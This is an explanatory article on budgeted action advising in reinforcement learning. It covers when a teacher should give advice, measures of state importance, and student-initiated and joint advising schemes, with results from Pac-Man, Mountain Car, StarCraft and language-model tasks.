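# Action Advising Under a Fixed Teacher Budget in Reinforcement Learning

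## What is action advising, and why is the teacher's budget limited?

Action advising is a way to speed up reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns a task by trial and error. A teacher, which may be another program or a person, watches the learning program, called the student, and occasionally suggests which action to take in its current situation. The teacher can give only a fixed number of suggestions, called the advice budget, over the whole of training. Most research on the subject is about when suggestions help most and who should choose those moments.

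### Reinforcement learning in brief

At each step of a task, a reinforcement-learning agent observes the state of its environment (in Pac-Man, the positions of the player, the ghosts and the remaining food), takes one of the available actions, and receives a numerical reward. The environment then moves to a new state. Most tasks in this literature consist of episodes, such as one game of Pac-Man played until a ghost catches the player. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose an action in each state. Learning means improving the policy so that it collects more reward over the long run.

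Many agents do this by way of Q-values. The Q-value Q(s, a) is an estimate of the total future reward from taking action a in state s. An agent with accurate Q-values can simply take the action with the highest one. At the start of training the estimates are poor, and the agent corrects them as it goes. The textbook overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the best-known correction rule, Q-learning, which amounts to this:

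Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + η [ r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here r is the reward the agent just received, s′ is the state it reached, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available there. The bracketed term is the difference between the agent's new estimate and its old one, and the step size η sets how much of that gap each update closes. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes distant rewards count for less. At γ = 0.99, for example, a reward of 1 that is 15 steps away is worth 0.86. Sarsa, the other algorithm common in advising experiments, differs from Q-learning only in using the Q-value of the action the agent actually takes next instead of the highest Q-value.

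An agent has to explore, because if it always took the action with the highest Q-value, it would never find out whether its low estimates were wrong. The usual method is ε-greedy exploration, in which the agent takes a random action with a small probability ε. *Teaching on a Budget* (Torrey and Taylor, 2013), the founding paper on budgeted advice, set ε to 0.05, or one random step in twenty.

Random exploration is easy to program but slow to produce good results. In the version of Pac-Man that Torrey and Taylor used, an agent acting at random scored about 250 points a game, while their better trained agents averaged 3,800. Their other test, Mountain Car, has a car at the bottom of a valley with an engine too weak to climb straight out. The car has to rock back and forth to build up speed, and the agent receives a reward of −1 at every step until the car reaches the top or the episode ends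 at 500 steps. A student learns almost nothing from a few random pushes, because no single push is rewarded and only a long run of well-timed ones gets the car out.

In a small task the Q-values fit in a table with one entry per state and action. Pac-Man has far too many states for that, so Torrey and Taylor described each state by a handful of features, such as distances to food and ghosts, and had the agent estimate Q-values as a weighted sum of them, learning the weights. Deep reinforcement learning replaces the weighted sum with a neural network. Deep agents that learn Q-values usually keep a replay memory, a store of past steps, each recorded as state, action, reward and next state, and train on random samples from it. According to *Reinforcement Learning*, this lets the agent learn from each step many times, and it makes training more stable because the samples in a batch are less alike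 than consecutive steps. *Learning on a Budget via Teacher Imitation* (2021) still described deep reinforcement learning as a fairly new domain for action advising.

### One step of advising

In the standard protocol, the teacher already has a good policy for the task, and that policy stays fixed while the student learns. Each step runs as follows.

1. The student meets a state, and the teacher observes it.
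2. The teacher either names the action its own policy would take there or stays silent.
3. If the teacher has named an action, the student takes it and the budget falls by one. If not, the student acts on its own and the budget stays as it was.
4. The environment returns a reward and a new state.
5. The student updates its Q-values for the action it took, by the same rule as always.

Once the budget runs out, the student continues without advice. *Learning to Teach Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2017) formalizes the teacher's decision as a choice, at each moment, between the student's available actions and an extra option, ⊥, which means "no advice". It also makes the usual assumption that the student always follows the advice.

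The student takes the advised action, observes the reward that follows, and adjusts an estimate, exactly as if it had chosen that action by chance. It does not record that the action was correct or try to imitate the teacher. Torrey and Taylor called advice "a particularly lucky form of exploration", and *Action Advising with Advice Imitation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes it in much the same way for deep learners. An algorithm that can already handle random exploratory actions therefore needs very little modification to take advice. However, a good suggestion whose reward arrives much later may have little visible effect at first, since the student has only its own estimates for judging whether the new state is better. A student with a replay memory stores the advised step with all the others and can reuse it in many later updates.

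The teacher and student need to share only a set of actions. They may use different learning algorithms and represent the world differently. In the 2013 Pac-Man experiments, some agents saw the game through 16 features that counted objects at various distances, while others used 7 features that were more carefully engineered, yet both kinds could follow the advice "go left". Torrey and Taylor wanted this flexibility so that two companies' agents could teach each other without being rebuilt, and because the same teaching methods might one day work on human students, who can't have Q-values copied into them.

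### Why the starting Q-values matter

Before learning starts, the designer has to choose initial Q-values (or the weights that determine them). Optimistic values start too high and fall with experience, while pessimistic values start too low and rise. This choice is fairly routine without a teacher, but Torrey and Taylor found that it matters a good deal when there is one.

To see why, suppose a state offers three actions and the episode ends after one choice. The advised action gives a reward of 10, the other two give 2, and the step size is one half. If all three Q-values start at 20, following the advice lowers the advised action's value to 15. The other two are still at 20, so the student tries them on its next two visits, lowering each to 11, and returns to the advised action only on the fourth visit. If all three values start at 0, following the advice raises the advised action's value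 to 5 while the others stay at 0, so the student repeats it on the next visit.

Optimistic values push a student to try untried actions, which works against advice. Torrey and Taylor (2013) reported that students with pessimistic values can benefit much more from advice, and they used pessimistic values in all their experiments. Taylor, Carboni and colleagues (2014) did the same in the longer journal version, *Reinforcement Learning Agents Providing Advice in Complex Video Games*. The 2013 paper shows no learning curves for the optimistic case, so the size of the difference is unclear. Either way, the early gains from advising come from students whose set-up made them more likely to benefit from it.

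### From asking for help to a fixed budget

The idea of a trainer who steps in during reinforcement learning goes back at least to *A Teaching Method for Reinforcement Learning* (Clouse and Utgoff, 1992). Researchers usually trace advising in its present form to Clouse's doctoral thesis at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, *On integrating apprentice learning and reinforcement learning* (1996), in which the learner asks for help. *Learning to Request Guidance in Emergent Communication* (Kolb, Lang and colleagues, 2019) describes this scheme, "Ask for help", as giving the agent one extra action, a call to a trainer, who then chooses the agent's move. The agent decides whether to call based on how uncertain it is about which action has the highest value. Clouse estimated this uncertainty from the gap between the highest and lowest Q-values in a state, since a learner that rates all its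 options about equally probably does not know what to do.

Control passed to the teacher in a two-page abstract, Torrey and Taylor's *Towards Student/Teacher Learning in Sequential Decision Tasks* (2012). Their example was a factory robot that has to instruct a newly arrived one from another manufacturer, without being an expert itself. They had no fixed budget yet. They started from an existing method, probabilistic policy reuse, in which an agent follows an old policy with some probability ψ that shrinks over time, and they let ψ be the teacher's probability of giving advice. Then they made that probability depend on the state. Teacher and student each counted how often they had made a non-zero update to their Q-values in a state, as a rough measure of confidence there. A teacher with no experience of a state kept silent. Otherwise it advised with probability

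p(s) = min( 1 − c_student(s) / (c_teacher(s) + d), ψ )

where the c's are the two counts and d is a delay that keeps the advice coming for longer. As the student's count catches up with the teacher's, the probability falls towards zero.

They tried this with 100 teacher–student pairs per experiment, on Mountain Car and a 20 × 20 maze taken from Clouse's work. The teachers had trained for only 20 episodes, so they were far from perfect. In Mountain Car, the state-specific rule beat the uniform one by a statistically significant margin. In the maze, the two rules did about equally well, but the state-specific rule used roughly a hundredth of the advice. The maze result is perhaps more relevant to later work, because it suggests that most of the advice was unnecessary and raises the question of how little would be enough.

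A year later, Torrey and Taylor limited the teacher to advising in a fixed number of states, n, and the problem was to choose which ones. They thought an exact answer was out of reach for all but the simplest tasks, so they proposed and compared several rules of thumb, which the next section covers. The budgets were small. In Pac-Man, students trained for 1,000 games with a budget of 1,000 pieces of advice, about half the number of steps in one well-played game. In Mountain Car, the budget was 100 pieces, also fewer than the steps in one good episode.

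### Why limit the advice at all?

The main reason Torrey and Taylor gave in 2013 for capping the teacher's advice was that future human students would have limited patience and attention. The students in the experiments were programs, which don't tire of advice. Torrey and Taylor's motivating example was the computer-game industry, where developers spend effort on building training sessions for new players. An agent that had mastered a game by itself might teach those players instead, but no player would put up with a prompt at every move. In the 2014 journal version, Taylor and colleagues gave limited patience and attention as one reason among others, no longer the primary one.

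Another reason for limiting the budget was that in some domains agents, whether machines or people, can exchange only a limited number of messages.

Too much advice could also make the student learn worse than it would with less. Torrey and Taylor thought this problem, called over-advising, could occur if teacher and student differed enough. This is plausible because a teacher's policy suits what the teacher can see and has learned, and a student that perceives the game differently may need a different policy. But at the budgets they tried, none of their teachers made a student worse, even when the two saw Pac-Man through different features, so the concern had no experimental support at that point.

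Many readers would now think first of a human teacher's limited time, but this reason for the budget was introduced later. In *Interactive Teaching Strategies for Agent Training*, Amir, Kamar and colleagues (2016) considered people who help train agents, such as a person in a semi-autonomous car who sometimes corrects its driving. They pointed out that the 2013 set-up limited the number of suggestions but still required the teacher to watch every state until the budget ran out, which people will not reliably do. Counting suggestions is appropriate if the budget is meant to protect the student's patience, but if it is meant to save the teacher's time, one must also count the states the teacher looks at without giving advice. Amir and colleagues measured this separately as teacher attention.

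Later work mostly takes the cap as given and justifies it in a line. *Action Advising with Advice Imitation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* cites limited communication and attention span, and *Expert-Free Online Transfer Learning in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) cites communication between the agents. Some recent papers still use a fixed total. In *Human-Allied Relational Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the agent asks an expert about its most uncertain state while the budget lasts, and then applies the advice through the same policy-reuse scheme that Torrey and Taylor built on in 2012. *When and What to Teach* (2026) sets a budget of teacher queries for agents that navigate websites, though each query returns the teacher's attempt at a whole task. The simulated advisor in *Broad-Persistent Advising in Interactive Reinforcement Learning via Latent State Encoding* (2026) instead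 gives advice at a set frequency of 0.5, and the paper's settings include no overall total. The amount of advice therefore grows with the length of training, so the results do not show how much a given number of suggestions can help.

### How researchers measure the gain

A student following advice will score well whether or not it has learned anything. To keep the teacher's skill out of the results, Torrey and Taylor paused training every few episodes and had the student play at least 30 evaluation episodes with no advice, no exploration and no learning. The average score at each pause gives one point on a learning curve. Because chance strongly affects any single run, they averaged each curve over at least 30 independent runs. Amir and colleagues followed nearly the same procedure, pausing after every 100 games.

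Torrey and Taylor expected advice to affect how fast a student learned, but not how well it finally performed. They therefore compared students by the area under the learning curve, which is the evaluation score summed over training. Suppose two students both score 500 at the first evaluation and 2,500 at the third, but at the second the advised student scores 2,000 and the other 1,000. Despite their equal final scores, the advised student's total is 5,000 and the other's is 4,000. Torrey and Taylor used t-tests to check whether differences in area were significant at the 95% confidence level.

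A percentage gain in area means little without the length of the run, which matters when comparing papers. If the two students in the example go on for ten more pauses at 2,500 each, their totals become 30,000 and 29,000, and the gain shrinks from 25% to about 3% although the teaching has not changed. The area also doesn't subtract anything for the advice itself or the teacher's attention, so the most reliable comparisons are between students trained for the same time on the same budget.

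## When should a teacher step in on its own initiative?

A teacher with a fixed budget has to decide, at each state the student reaches, whether to advise now or save the advice for later. Torrey and Taylor proposed four rules: early advising, importance advising, mistake correcting and predictive advising. Taylor and colleagues added alternating advice a year later. The five rules differ only in when the teacher gives advice.

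### The five rules

In early advising, the teacher advises in every state until the budget runs out, on the reasoning that students know least at the start. However, the advice then covers only a small part of the task. In Pac-Man, a student playing well on its teacher's advice would use up the budget in the middle of its first game and get no guidance on what to do once most of the food is gone.

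With alternating advice, the teacher advises once every m steps, so a budget of n lasts for nm steps instead of n. A budget of 50 with m = 4, for example, lasts for 200 steps. Between advised steps, the student chooses its own actions and sees more of the states near the teacher's usual path.

Unlike early and alternating advising, importance advising takes the current state into account. In some game states any move will do, but in others a single move can win or lose the game. For each state, the teacher calculates a number I(s) that measures how much the choice of action matters, and it advises only if I(s) is at least some threshold t. At t = 0 this is the same as early advising. If t is too high, few states qualify and much of the budget may go unused.

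Mistake correcting also takes account of what the student is about to do:

1. The student announces the action it intends to take.
2. The teacher compares this with the action its own policy would choose.
3. If the two differ and I(s) is at least t, the teacher gives advice and the budget falls by one. Otherwise the student goes ahead with its own choice, at no cost to the budget.

A "mistake" here is any case where the student intends a different action from the one the teacher would choose. In the standard protocol the teacher doesn't know what the student intends to do, so Torrey and Taylor regarded mistake correcting as an upper bound on what a teacher could achieve when the student doesn't announce its actions in advance.

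In predictive advising, the student doesn't announce its next action, so the teacher has to predict it. The teacher records which action the student takes in each state and trains a classifier on these records. Before each step, it applies the same test as in mistake correcting, using the classifier's prediction in place of the announced action. With perfect predictions, the two rules are identical. The teacher wastes a piece of advice when the classifier wrongly predicts a mistake, and misses a chance to help when the classifier fails to predict one.

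A student's actions are hard to predict because the student changes as it learns, so old examples go out of date. It also takes some random exploratory actions, which nobody can predict. Torrey and Taylor used a support vector machine, a standard type of classifier, and retrained it after every episode using only that episode's steps, which took about a second.

### Measuring how much a state matters

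If all the actions in a state have the same Q-value, the choice between them doesn't matter. Torrey and Taylor therefore measured importance by the range of the teacher's Q-values:

I(s) = max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a)

Clouse's "Ask for help" scheme had used the same gap, but with the learner's own half-trained Q-values.

Taylor and colleagues objected that the range ignores everything between the two extremes. They proposed two alternatives that use every Q-value. With Q̄(s) as the average Q-value over the |A| actions, the variance is

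I_V(s) = (1/|A|) · Σ [Q(s, a) − Q̄(s)]²

and the mean absolute deviation is

I_D(s) = (1/|A|) · Σ |Q(s, a) − Q̄(s)|

They also offered the absolute deviation because squaring gives extra weight to extreme Q-values and makes the threshold harder to tune.

The table below applies the three measures to invented states with four actions each. The last column gives the average loss from acting at random, which is the best Q-value minus the average Q-value.

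| State | Q-values | Range | Variance | Mean absolute deviation | Average loss from a random action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only one good action | 100, 0, 0, 0 | 100 | 1,875 | 37.5 | 75 |
| Only one bad action | 100, 100, 100, 0 | 100 | 1,875 | 37.5 | 25 |
| Evenly spread actions | 100, 70, 30, 0 | 100 | 1,450 | 35 | 50 |

When only one action is good, the average Q-value is 25 and the deviations from it are 75, −25, −25 and −25. The variance is therefore (5,625 + 3 × 625) / 4 = 1,875, and the mean absolute deviation is 150 / 4 = 37.5. When only one action is bad, the deviations have the same sizes with opposite signs, and all three formulas give the same results as before because they measure only spread. But a student choosing at random loses three times as much on average when only one action is good, so advice is worth more when good actions are rare than when bad actions are rare.

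The newer measures can do worse than the range. A random student loses twice as much in the evenly spread state as in the one with a single bad action. The range rates the two states as equally important, but the variance and the absolute deviation both rate the evenly spread state as less important.

In *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018) used the best Q-value minus the average (the last column of the table) to find the states that would best show people what a robot has learned. The aim was to help people know when to take over from the robot. The same measure would suit a teacher whose student is a complete beginner.

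Most students don't choose at random, though. By the teacher's estimates, the benefit of advice at a given step is the Q-value of the advised action minus that of the action the student would otherwise take. The range equals this difference when the student is about to choose the worst action, and Huang and colleagues' measure equals its average when the student chooses at random. In mistake correcting, the teacher knows which action the student has chosen, but checks only whether it differs from the one the teacher would take. Suppose that in the state with one bad action, the teacher would take the first of the three good actions and the student announces the second. If the threshold is 100 or lower, the teacher uses a piece of advice that doesn't benefit the student.

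A rule that avoids this waste appears in *Guarded Policy Optimization with Imperfect Online Demonstrations* (Xue, Peng and colleagues, 2023). Here the teacher takes control only if

V(s) − E[Q(s, a)] > ε

where V(s) is the value the teacher expects from acting by its own policy, E[Q(s, a)] is the average of the teacher's Q-values over the actions the student might take, and ε is the loss the teacher will tolerate. The example given is a student driver who wants to overtake a slow car while a cautious teacher would stay behind it. A teacher that corrects every difference will never let the student overtake. Under the value rule the student may overtake if the teacher's estimates show that this costs little or nothing.

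Xue and colleagues also proved limits on how far the combined performance of teacher and student can fall below the teacher's own during training. The limit grows in proportion to 1/(1 − γ) with the value rule, where γ is the discount factor, and to 1/(1 − γ)² with a rule based on differences in action. At γ = 0.99 these factors are 100 and 10,000. The formulas contain other terms and define ε differently, so the two rules can't be compared by these factors alone. The limits also describe the worst case during training and don't measure how much the student learns.

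Some researchers use the value gap to simulate human experts. In *RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023), a simulated expert intervenes with a probability such as 0.95 whenever the gap is large enough, and the baseline is an expert who intervenes at random.

The teacher's Q-values have another limitation, which is that they assume the teacher will also play the rest of the episode. In action advising the student takes over again at the next step. Chasing an edible ghost may be worth 200 points to an expert but very little to a beginner who can't catch it. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *UOPD*, gave a formula that allows for this. They proved that the expected gain in score from a teacher's interventions equals the expected sum, over the steps where it intervenes, of

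Q_student(s, teacher's action) − Q_student(s, student's action)

where Q_student is the expected reward if the student plays on alone afterwards. This is the gain within the current episode. How much the student learns also depends on how often it will meet similar states again, and none of these measures includes that.

### Results in Pac-Man and Mountain Car

Torrey and Taylor compared the four rules from their 2013 paper with each other and with unadvised learning. The table shows the experiments in which teacher and student used the same learning algorithm and represented the task in the same way. In Mountain Car, "fine" and "coarse" refer to the grids that divide the car's possible positions and speeds.

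| Task and student | Budget | Best threshold | Prediction accuracy | Differences that were not significant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pac-Man, 16 features, Sarsa | 1,000 | 50 | 79% | Mistake correcting and predictive advising |
| Pac-Man, 7 features, Sarsa | 1,000 | 200 | 86% | Early advising and no advice |
| Mountain Car, fine grid, Sarsa | 100 | 175 | 45% | Predictive and early advising |
| Mountain Car, coarse grid, Q-learning | 100 | 180 | 52% | Predictive advising, early advising and no advice |

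In Pac-Man, mistake correcting consistently beat importance advising, which was slightly but consistently better than early advising. Predictive advising also beat importance advising, and it matched mistake correcting with 16-feature students. These students had a simpler policy to learn, and all the rules helped them. The 7-feature students, who eventually play much better, got no significant benefit from early advising, so whether advice helped them depended on when it was given.

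The best teachers of 16-feature students gave most of their advice within the first 10 games. With 7-feature students, the best teachers took 20 games for importance advising, 60 for predictive advising and 100 for mistake correcting. On a budget of 1,000 pieces of advice, that averages about 50, 17 and 10 per game. Mistake correcting, the most successful rule, was also the slowest to use up its budget, so the experiment can't separate the benefit of choosing the right states from the benefit of spreading advice over more games. Separating them would require a comparison with a teacher that spread its advice over 100 games without regard to the state.

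More accurate prediction also didn't guarantee a better result. Predictive advising matched mistake correcting with the 16-feature students, where its accuracy was 79%, but not with the 7-feature students, where it was 86%. Torrey and Taylor's explanation was that wasted advice matters less to a student who benefits from almost any schedule.

The methods differed less in Mountain Car. No single push wins or loses an episode, although importance rises and falls as the car rocks back and forth. Mistake correcting and importance advising tended to have a small advantage. Predictive advising did no better than early advising, probably because its predictions were poor. In preliminary tests, their accuracy was about 50% at best, compared with 33% for guessing among the three actions. The classifier had between 1,024 and 2,048 features but only 150 to 500 examples from the latest episode. Older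 examples would have given it more data, but the student's behavior had changed since then.

### StarCraft and the alternative measures

Taylor and colleagues tried a harder game with a much smaller budget. In their simplified version of StarCraft, the student controls a soldier called a Marine against a creature called a Zergling. The Zergling always wins at close range, so the Marine has to shoot it from behind a barrier. An episode can last up to 1,000 actions, but the teacher could give only 50 pieces of advice in all of training. The "good" teacher had trained for 500 episodes and averaged a reward of 16.2, out of a possible 20 or so.

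Every rule they tested did significantly better than learning without advice. Early advising, alternating advice and importance advising did not differ significantly from one another, whether the teacher measured importance by range or by variance. Mistake correcting was significantly better than all three. It did slightly better with variance than with range, but the difference was not significant. They did not try predictive advising in StarCraft.

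Alternating advice, which spreads the advice out without regard to the state, was no better than giving it all at the start. This helps with the question that the Pac-Man experiments left open, because it suggests that mistake correcting succeeds mainly because of the states it selects. The evidence is limited, since each curve averages only 15 runs and could easily miss real differences between the weaker rules.

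In Pac-Man, with a Q-learning student and importance advising, neither the variance nor the absolute deviation performed significantly differently from the range with a threshold of 100. One reason may be that a Pac-Man corridor offers only two moves. With two moves, all three measures rank states in the same order, because the variance is a quarter of the squared range and the absolute deviation is half the range. The thresholds also differed in strictness. In a two-move state, the variance threshold of 9,000 corresponds to a range of about 190, and the absolute deviation threshold of 60 corresponds to a range of 120. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about which measure is best when there are many actions.

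An independent test in 2017 supported mistake correcting. In *Agent-advising Approaches in an Interactive Reinforcement Learning Scenario*, Cruz, Wueppen and colleagues simulated a robot doing a domestic cleaning task. The robot collected more reward and learned faster with mistake correcting than with early advising, importance advising or advice given at random moments. Researchers still used the range to measure importance, however. *Teaching on a Budget in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), for example, restates importance advising with the same formula.

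### Choosing the threshold

All the 2013 rules except early advising depend on the threshold t. Torrey and Taylor tried ten values for each teacher, evenly spaced over the range of importance that teacher had measured, and reported the best one. This gave importance advising ten chances to beat early advising, which had only one. If the threshold made no real difference and the ten comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one significant result in favour of importance advising would be about 22%, compared with 2.5% for a single comparison. Neighbouring thresholds produce similar results, so the true figure is lower, but the advantage over early advising is still less certain than the significance tests imply. Comparing mistake correcting with importance advising is fairer, because each had ten tries.

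Tuning the threshold is also a practical problem. Trying ten values means training students ten times and using the advice budget each time, which defeats the purpose if advice is scarce. The best threshold in the 7-feature experiment was four times as high as in the 16-feature one, so a value that works for one teacher may not suit another. A bad choice can undo most of the teacher's help. When Taylor and colleagues raised the range threshold from 100 to 250 in Pac-Man, the student did little better than without a teacher.

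Zhang and colleagues avoid this search by setting the threshold during training. Their students are small language models that carry out tasks over many turns, such as finding and moving objects in ALFWorld, a simulated household described in text. At each turn the student proposes an action, and a larger model, the teacher, estimates how plausible it is. If the teacher's uncertainty about the action exceeds the threshold, its own action replaces the student's. The program recalculates the threshold before each episode from recent uncertainty scores. To intervene in 10% of turns, for example, it would use the 90th percentile of those scores. This controls the rate of advice but not the total, so a teacher with a fixed budget would also need to estimate how many turns remain.

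The first experiment tested the timing of advice without any learning, with exactly one correction allowed per task. The student completed about 14% of the ALFWorld tasks alone, 16% with a correction at a random step and 26% with a correction at a low-confidence step. Random and low-confidence corrections gave the same amount of help, so the difference between them came from timing. The gap was smaller when the student also learned from the corrections. Students then completed 88.8% of unfamiliar ALFWorld tasks with corrections at low-confidence steps and 83.8% with random ones.

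More help was not always better. On WebShop, a simulated online shop, the standard schedule reduced the teacher's share of turns from 30% to 5% over training, and the student then completed 69.3% of tasks. When the share fell only from 50% to 30%, the student completed 59.4%, less than the 64.6% it completed with random corrections on the standard schedule. Unlike the Pac-Man students, this student also trains to imitate the teacher's actions, so these results support careful timing in general but don't directly validate the older rules.

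Without a threshold, even a capable teacher may step in too early and too often. *AI Assistants Overassist* (Teo, Jain and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 1,500 problems in mathematics, code debugging and brain teasers. A language model acting as teacher read a weaker model's reasoning 50 characters at a time and could interrupt once per problem. On average the teachers interrupted on 90% of problems, after reading only 18% of the student's reasoning, so most of them were in effect using early advising. GPT-5.2 interrupted on 98% of the problems that the student would have solved anyway. Telling the models to intervene only if truly necessary made little difference.

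When the same teachers could read the whole attempt and see whether the answer was right, they intervened on 54% of problems and on fewer than 3% of the problems the student had solved. They could evidently hold back, but couldn't tell from the first few lines whether the student would succeed. A teacher in ordinary action advising doesn't know how the episode will end either. The benchmark didn't limit total interruptions, so it doesn't show how these models would behave under a budget. *DICE* (2026) describes a similar problem in an existing mathematics tutor, which kept guiding a student for three unnecessary turns after a correct solution.

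### Newer measures of importance

Grushin, Woods and colleagues (2024), in *Criticality and Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning*, tested how well a range-based measure predicts real losses. They took trained agents playing the Atari games Pong and Beamrider, replaced their actions with random ones for n steps, and measured the average drop in reward over repeated simulations. They called this drop "true criticality". At n = 1, it is the quantity that Huang and colleagues estimated from Q-values. They used the range of the agent's Q-values as a substitute that takes less compute, or the range of the log-probabilities for agents that produce probabilities instead.

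The easily computed measure was only weakly and noisily related to the true losses, but it still identified many of the dangerous moments. Grushin and colleagues converted it into a safety margin, the number of random actions an agent can probably take before its expected loss exceeds a chosen limit. For one Beamrider agent, the 5% of moments with the lowest margins contained 47% of its losses. The researchers did not test whether stepping in at those moments would have prevented the losses.

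Their results also show a weakness in any measure that considers one action at a time. In Beamrider, a single random action rarely did much harm unless the easily computed measure was high, but sixteen random actions in a row usually did, even where that measure was low. A beginner is likely to make several mistakes in a row, so a state that looks unimportant for one action may still be a good place for advice.

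Policies without Q-values need a different measure, and a common choice is entropy, which is high when a policy spreads its probability over many actions and low when it concentrates it on one. Researchers disagree about whether high or low entropy marks an important state. Huang and colleagues looked for low entropy, while *CARL* (2025), a method for training language-model agents, treats high entropy as the sign of a critical state. *DiVeR* (2026) applies a similar idea to robots by sampling several candidate actions and measuring how much their internal representations differ. The differences tend to be small while the robot arm moves through free space and larger just before it grasps an object.

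The disagreement probably comes from how the policies were trained. Huang and colleagues' training method rewarded randomness, so their policies acted randomly wherever the choice made little difference, and a strong preference meant that the choice mattered. Without such a reward, a policy may spread its probability because it hasn't learned which action is best. Low entropy in a well-trained teacher and high entropy in its student could both be useful signs for advising, but the teacher would need to know which kind of policy it was measuring. The formula is also easy to get backwards. *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories* (2024), which compares several importance measures, describes one as negative entropy but prints the formula for ordinary entropy, which would rank the states in the opposite order.

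### One long intervention or many short ones?

The five rules treat each piece of advice separately, but some skills need a run of good actions. In *PIVOT* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a small language model learned to solve logic puzzles that it almost never solved alone. In two of every eight attempts, a stronger model took over for a stretch of text and then let the student continue. The researchers fixed the teacher's total at about 8,000 tokens (words or parts of words) per puzzle and varied the number of interventions. On the number puzzle Survo, the student solved 50.7% of new puzzles after training with two long interventions, 43.5% with four and 33.5% with eight short ones. The other two games showed the same pattern.

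Accuracy was higher in all three games when the student wrote 512 tokens before the teacher took over than when the teacher started at once. On Minesweeper, it rose from 14.8% to 19.3%. The benefit disappeared if the teacher wrote those opening tokens instead, so the student seems to have gained from having its own attempt continued or corrected. But when the teacher waited for 2,048 tokens, Minesweeper accuracy fell to 12.5%, partly because the student more often ran out of space to finish.

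Yang and colleagues also trained the student to match the teacher's text. A short passage of reasoning, unlike a single Pac-Man move, may end before it is useful. Their result may be more relevant to tasks like Mountain Car, where one good push achieves little without the next. Alternating advice would suit such tasks poorly because it interrupts the sequence of actions by design.

### What the better rules require

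Mistake correcting was the most reliable of the original rules, but it requires the student to announce its intended action at every step, even when the teacher gives no advice. This is easy between two programs on one computer but much harder when communication is limited or the student is a person. *Expert-Free Online Transfer Learning in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* describes predictive advising as a way to reduce this communication.

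With predictive advising, the student no longer has to announce its intended actions, but the teacher still has to watch constantly. A Pac-Man game lasts at most 2,000 steps, so a mistake-correcting teacher that spreads 1,000 pieces of advice over 100 games may have to look at as many as 200,000 states.

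## Should the student ask for advice, or should both sides decide?

The advice budget doesn't cover the time a teacher spends watching the student. One way to reduce that time is to let the student decide when it needs help. The student may know where its own knowledge is weak, but the teacher understands the task better. In 2016, Amir and colleagues compared student-initiated and teacher-initiated advice in Pac-Man, and also tried combining them. *Improving Reinforcement Learning with Human Assistance* (2021) still listed the choice between them as an open problem.

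### Two measures of attention

Amir and colleagues kept the limit on advice and measured the teacher's attention by the number of states the teacher has to assess and by the duration of teaching, which ends at the last of those states. If one teacher looks at 10 states in each of 100 games and another looks at all 1,000 states of a single game, both assess the same number of states, but the first has to be available for 100 times as many games.

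Which measure matters more depends on the teacher's situation. A person helping a semi-autonomous car to improve is in the car whenever it drives, so a long teaching period takes up no extra time. But checking the car's decisions takes effort, and taking over the controls takes more, so the aim is to reduce the number of states assessed and the number of interventions. An expert who comes to a laboratory to train a robot has set aside the time to watch it, so the aim is to finish sooner. Because these needs differ, Amir and colleagues reported both measures and didn't set a limit on either.

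### Three rules for asking

The student can't use the teacher's Q-values, so it has to judge from its own estimates or past experience. Amir and colleagues tested three rules.

With Ask Important, the student applies the usual importance formula to its own Q-values and asks for advice when

max Q_student(s, a) − min Q_student(s, a) > 50

With Ask Uncertain, which comes from Clouse, the student asks when the same range is small:

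max Q_student(s, a) − min Q_student(s, a) < 30

The two rules use the range in opposite ways, the first as a measure of the state's importance and the second as a measure of the student's confidence. No state satisfies both conditions, and the student asks under neither rule when the range is between 30 and 50.

Ask Unfamiliar ignores Q-values. The student compares the features of its current state with those of every state it has visited, finds the nearest one, NN(s), and asks when

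distance(s, NN(s)) > d

Distance here means the straight-line (Euclidean) distance between the two lists of features, and d is the average distance to a nearest neighbour. Amir and colleagues took this idea from Chernova and Veloso's work on robots that request demonstrations. They chose the thresholds of 50 and 30 by trial, so these rules have the same tuning problem as the teacher's.

### The joint scheme

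In jointly initiated advising, the student decides when the teacher should look, and the teacher decides whether to spend advice.

1. The student applies one of the asking rules. If the rule doesn't tell it to ask, it acts alone and the teacher doesn't see the state.
2. If the student calls, the teacher looks at the state and applies a rule of its own, such as mistake correcting.
3. If the teacher gives advice, it keeps watching the states that follow until the student no longer needs help.
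4. The teacher then stops watching until the next call.

A half-trained student's Q-values are too noisy for deciding how to use scarce advice, but they may still be good enough to rule out many states. The teacher can then reject unnecessary requests. Amir and colleagues added the continued watching because a teacher that is already watching can judge whether the next few states also need advice, and doesn't have to switch repeatedly between tasks. They also tried it with the purely student-initiated rules, where it made no significant difference. Yang and colleagues later found that a few long interventions taught language models more than many short ones, which gives the idea some support, though in a very different setting.

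### Results in Pac-Man

The students used the 7-feature version of Pac-Man and trained alone for 100 games before training with the teacher. Mistake correcting with an importance threshold of 200, which Amir and colleagues call Correct Important, was clearly the best of the rules in which only one side decides. After 200 games with the teacher, students trained under this rule averaged 3,056 points, compared with 2,688 for the next best rule.

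It also required far more watching. The table compares it with the most demanding student rule, Ask Unfamiliar, and the joint rule that combines Ask Important with mistake correcting.

| Scheme | Score after 200 games | States watched | Duration in games | States watched per piece of advice, if the budget was 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistake correcting | 3,056 | 72,382 | 90 | 72 |
| Joint rule | About the same | 64,711 | 140 | 65 |
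| Ask Unfamiliar | 2,688 at most | 6,359 | Under 40 | 6 |

The last column assumes a budget of 1,000 pieces of advice, since the 2016 paper doesn't state one. That figure is the most likely because Amir and colleagues took their features and learning settings from Torrey and Taylor, whose best mistake-correcting teacher spread 1,000 pieces of advice over 100 games, close to the 90 games here. A different budget would change the numbers in the column but not the ratios between them.

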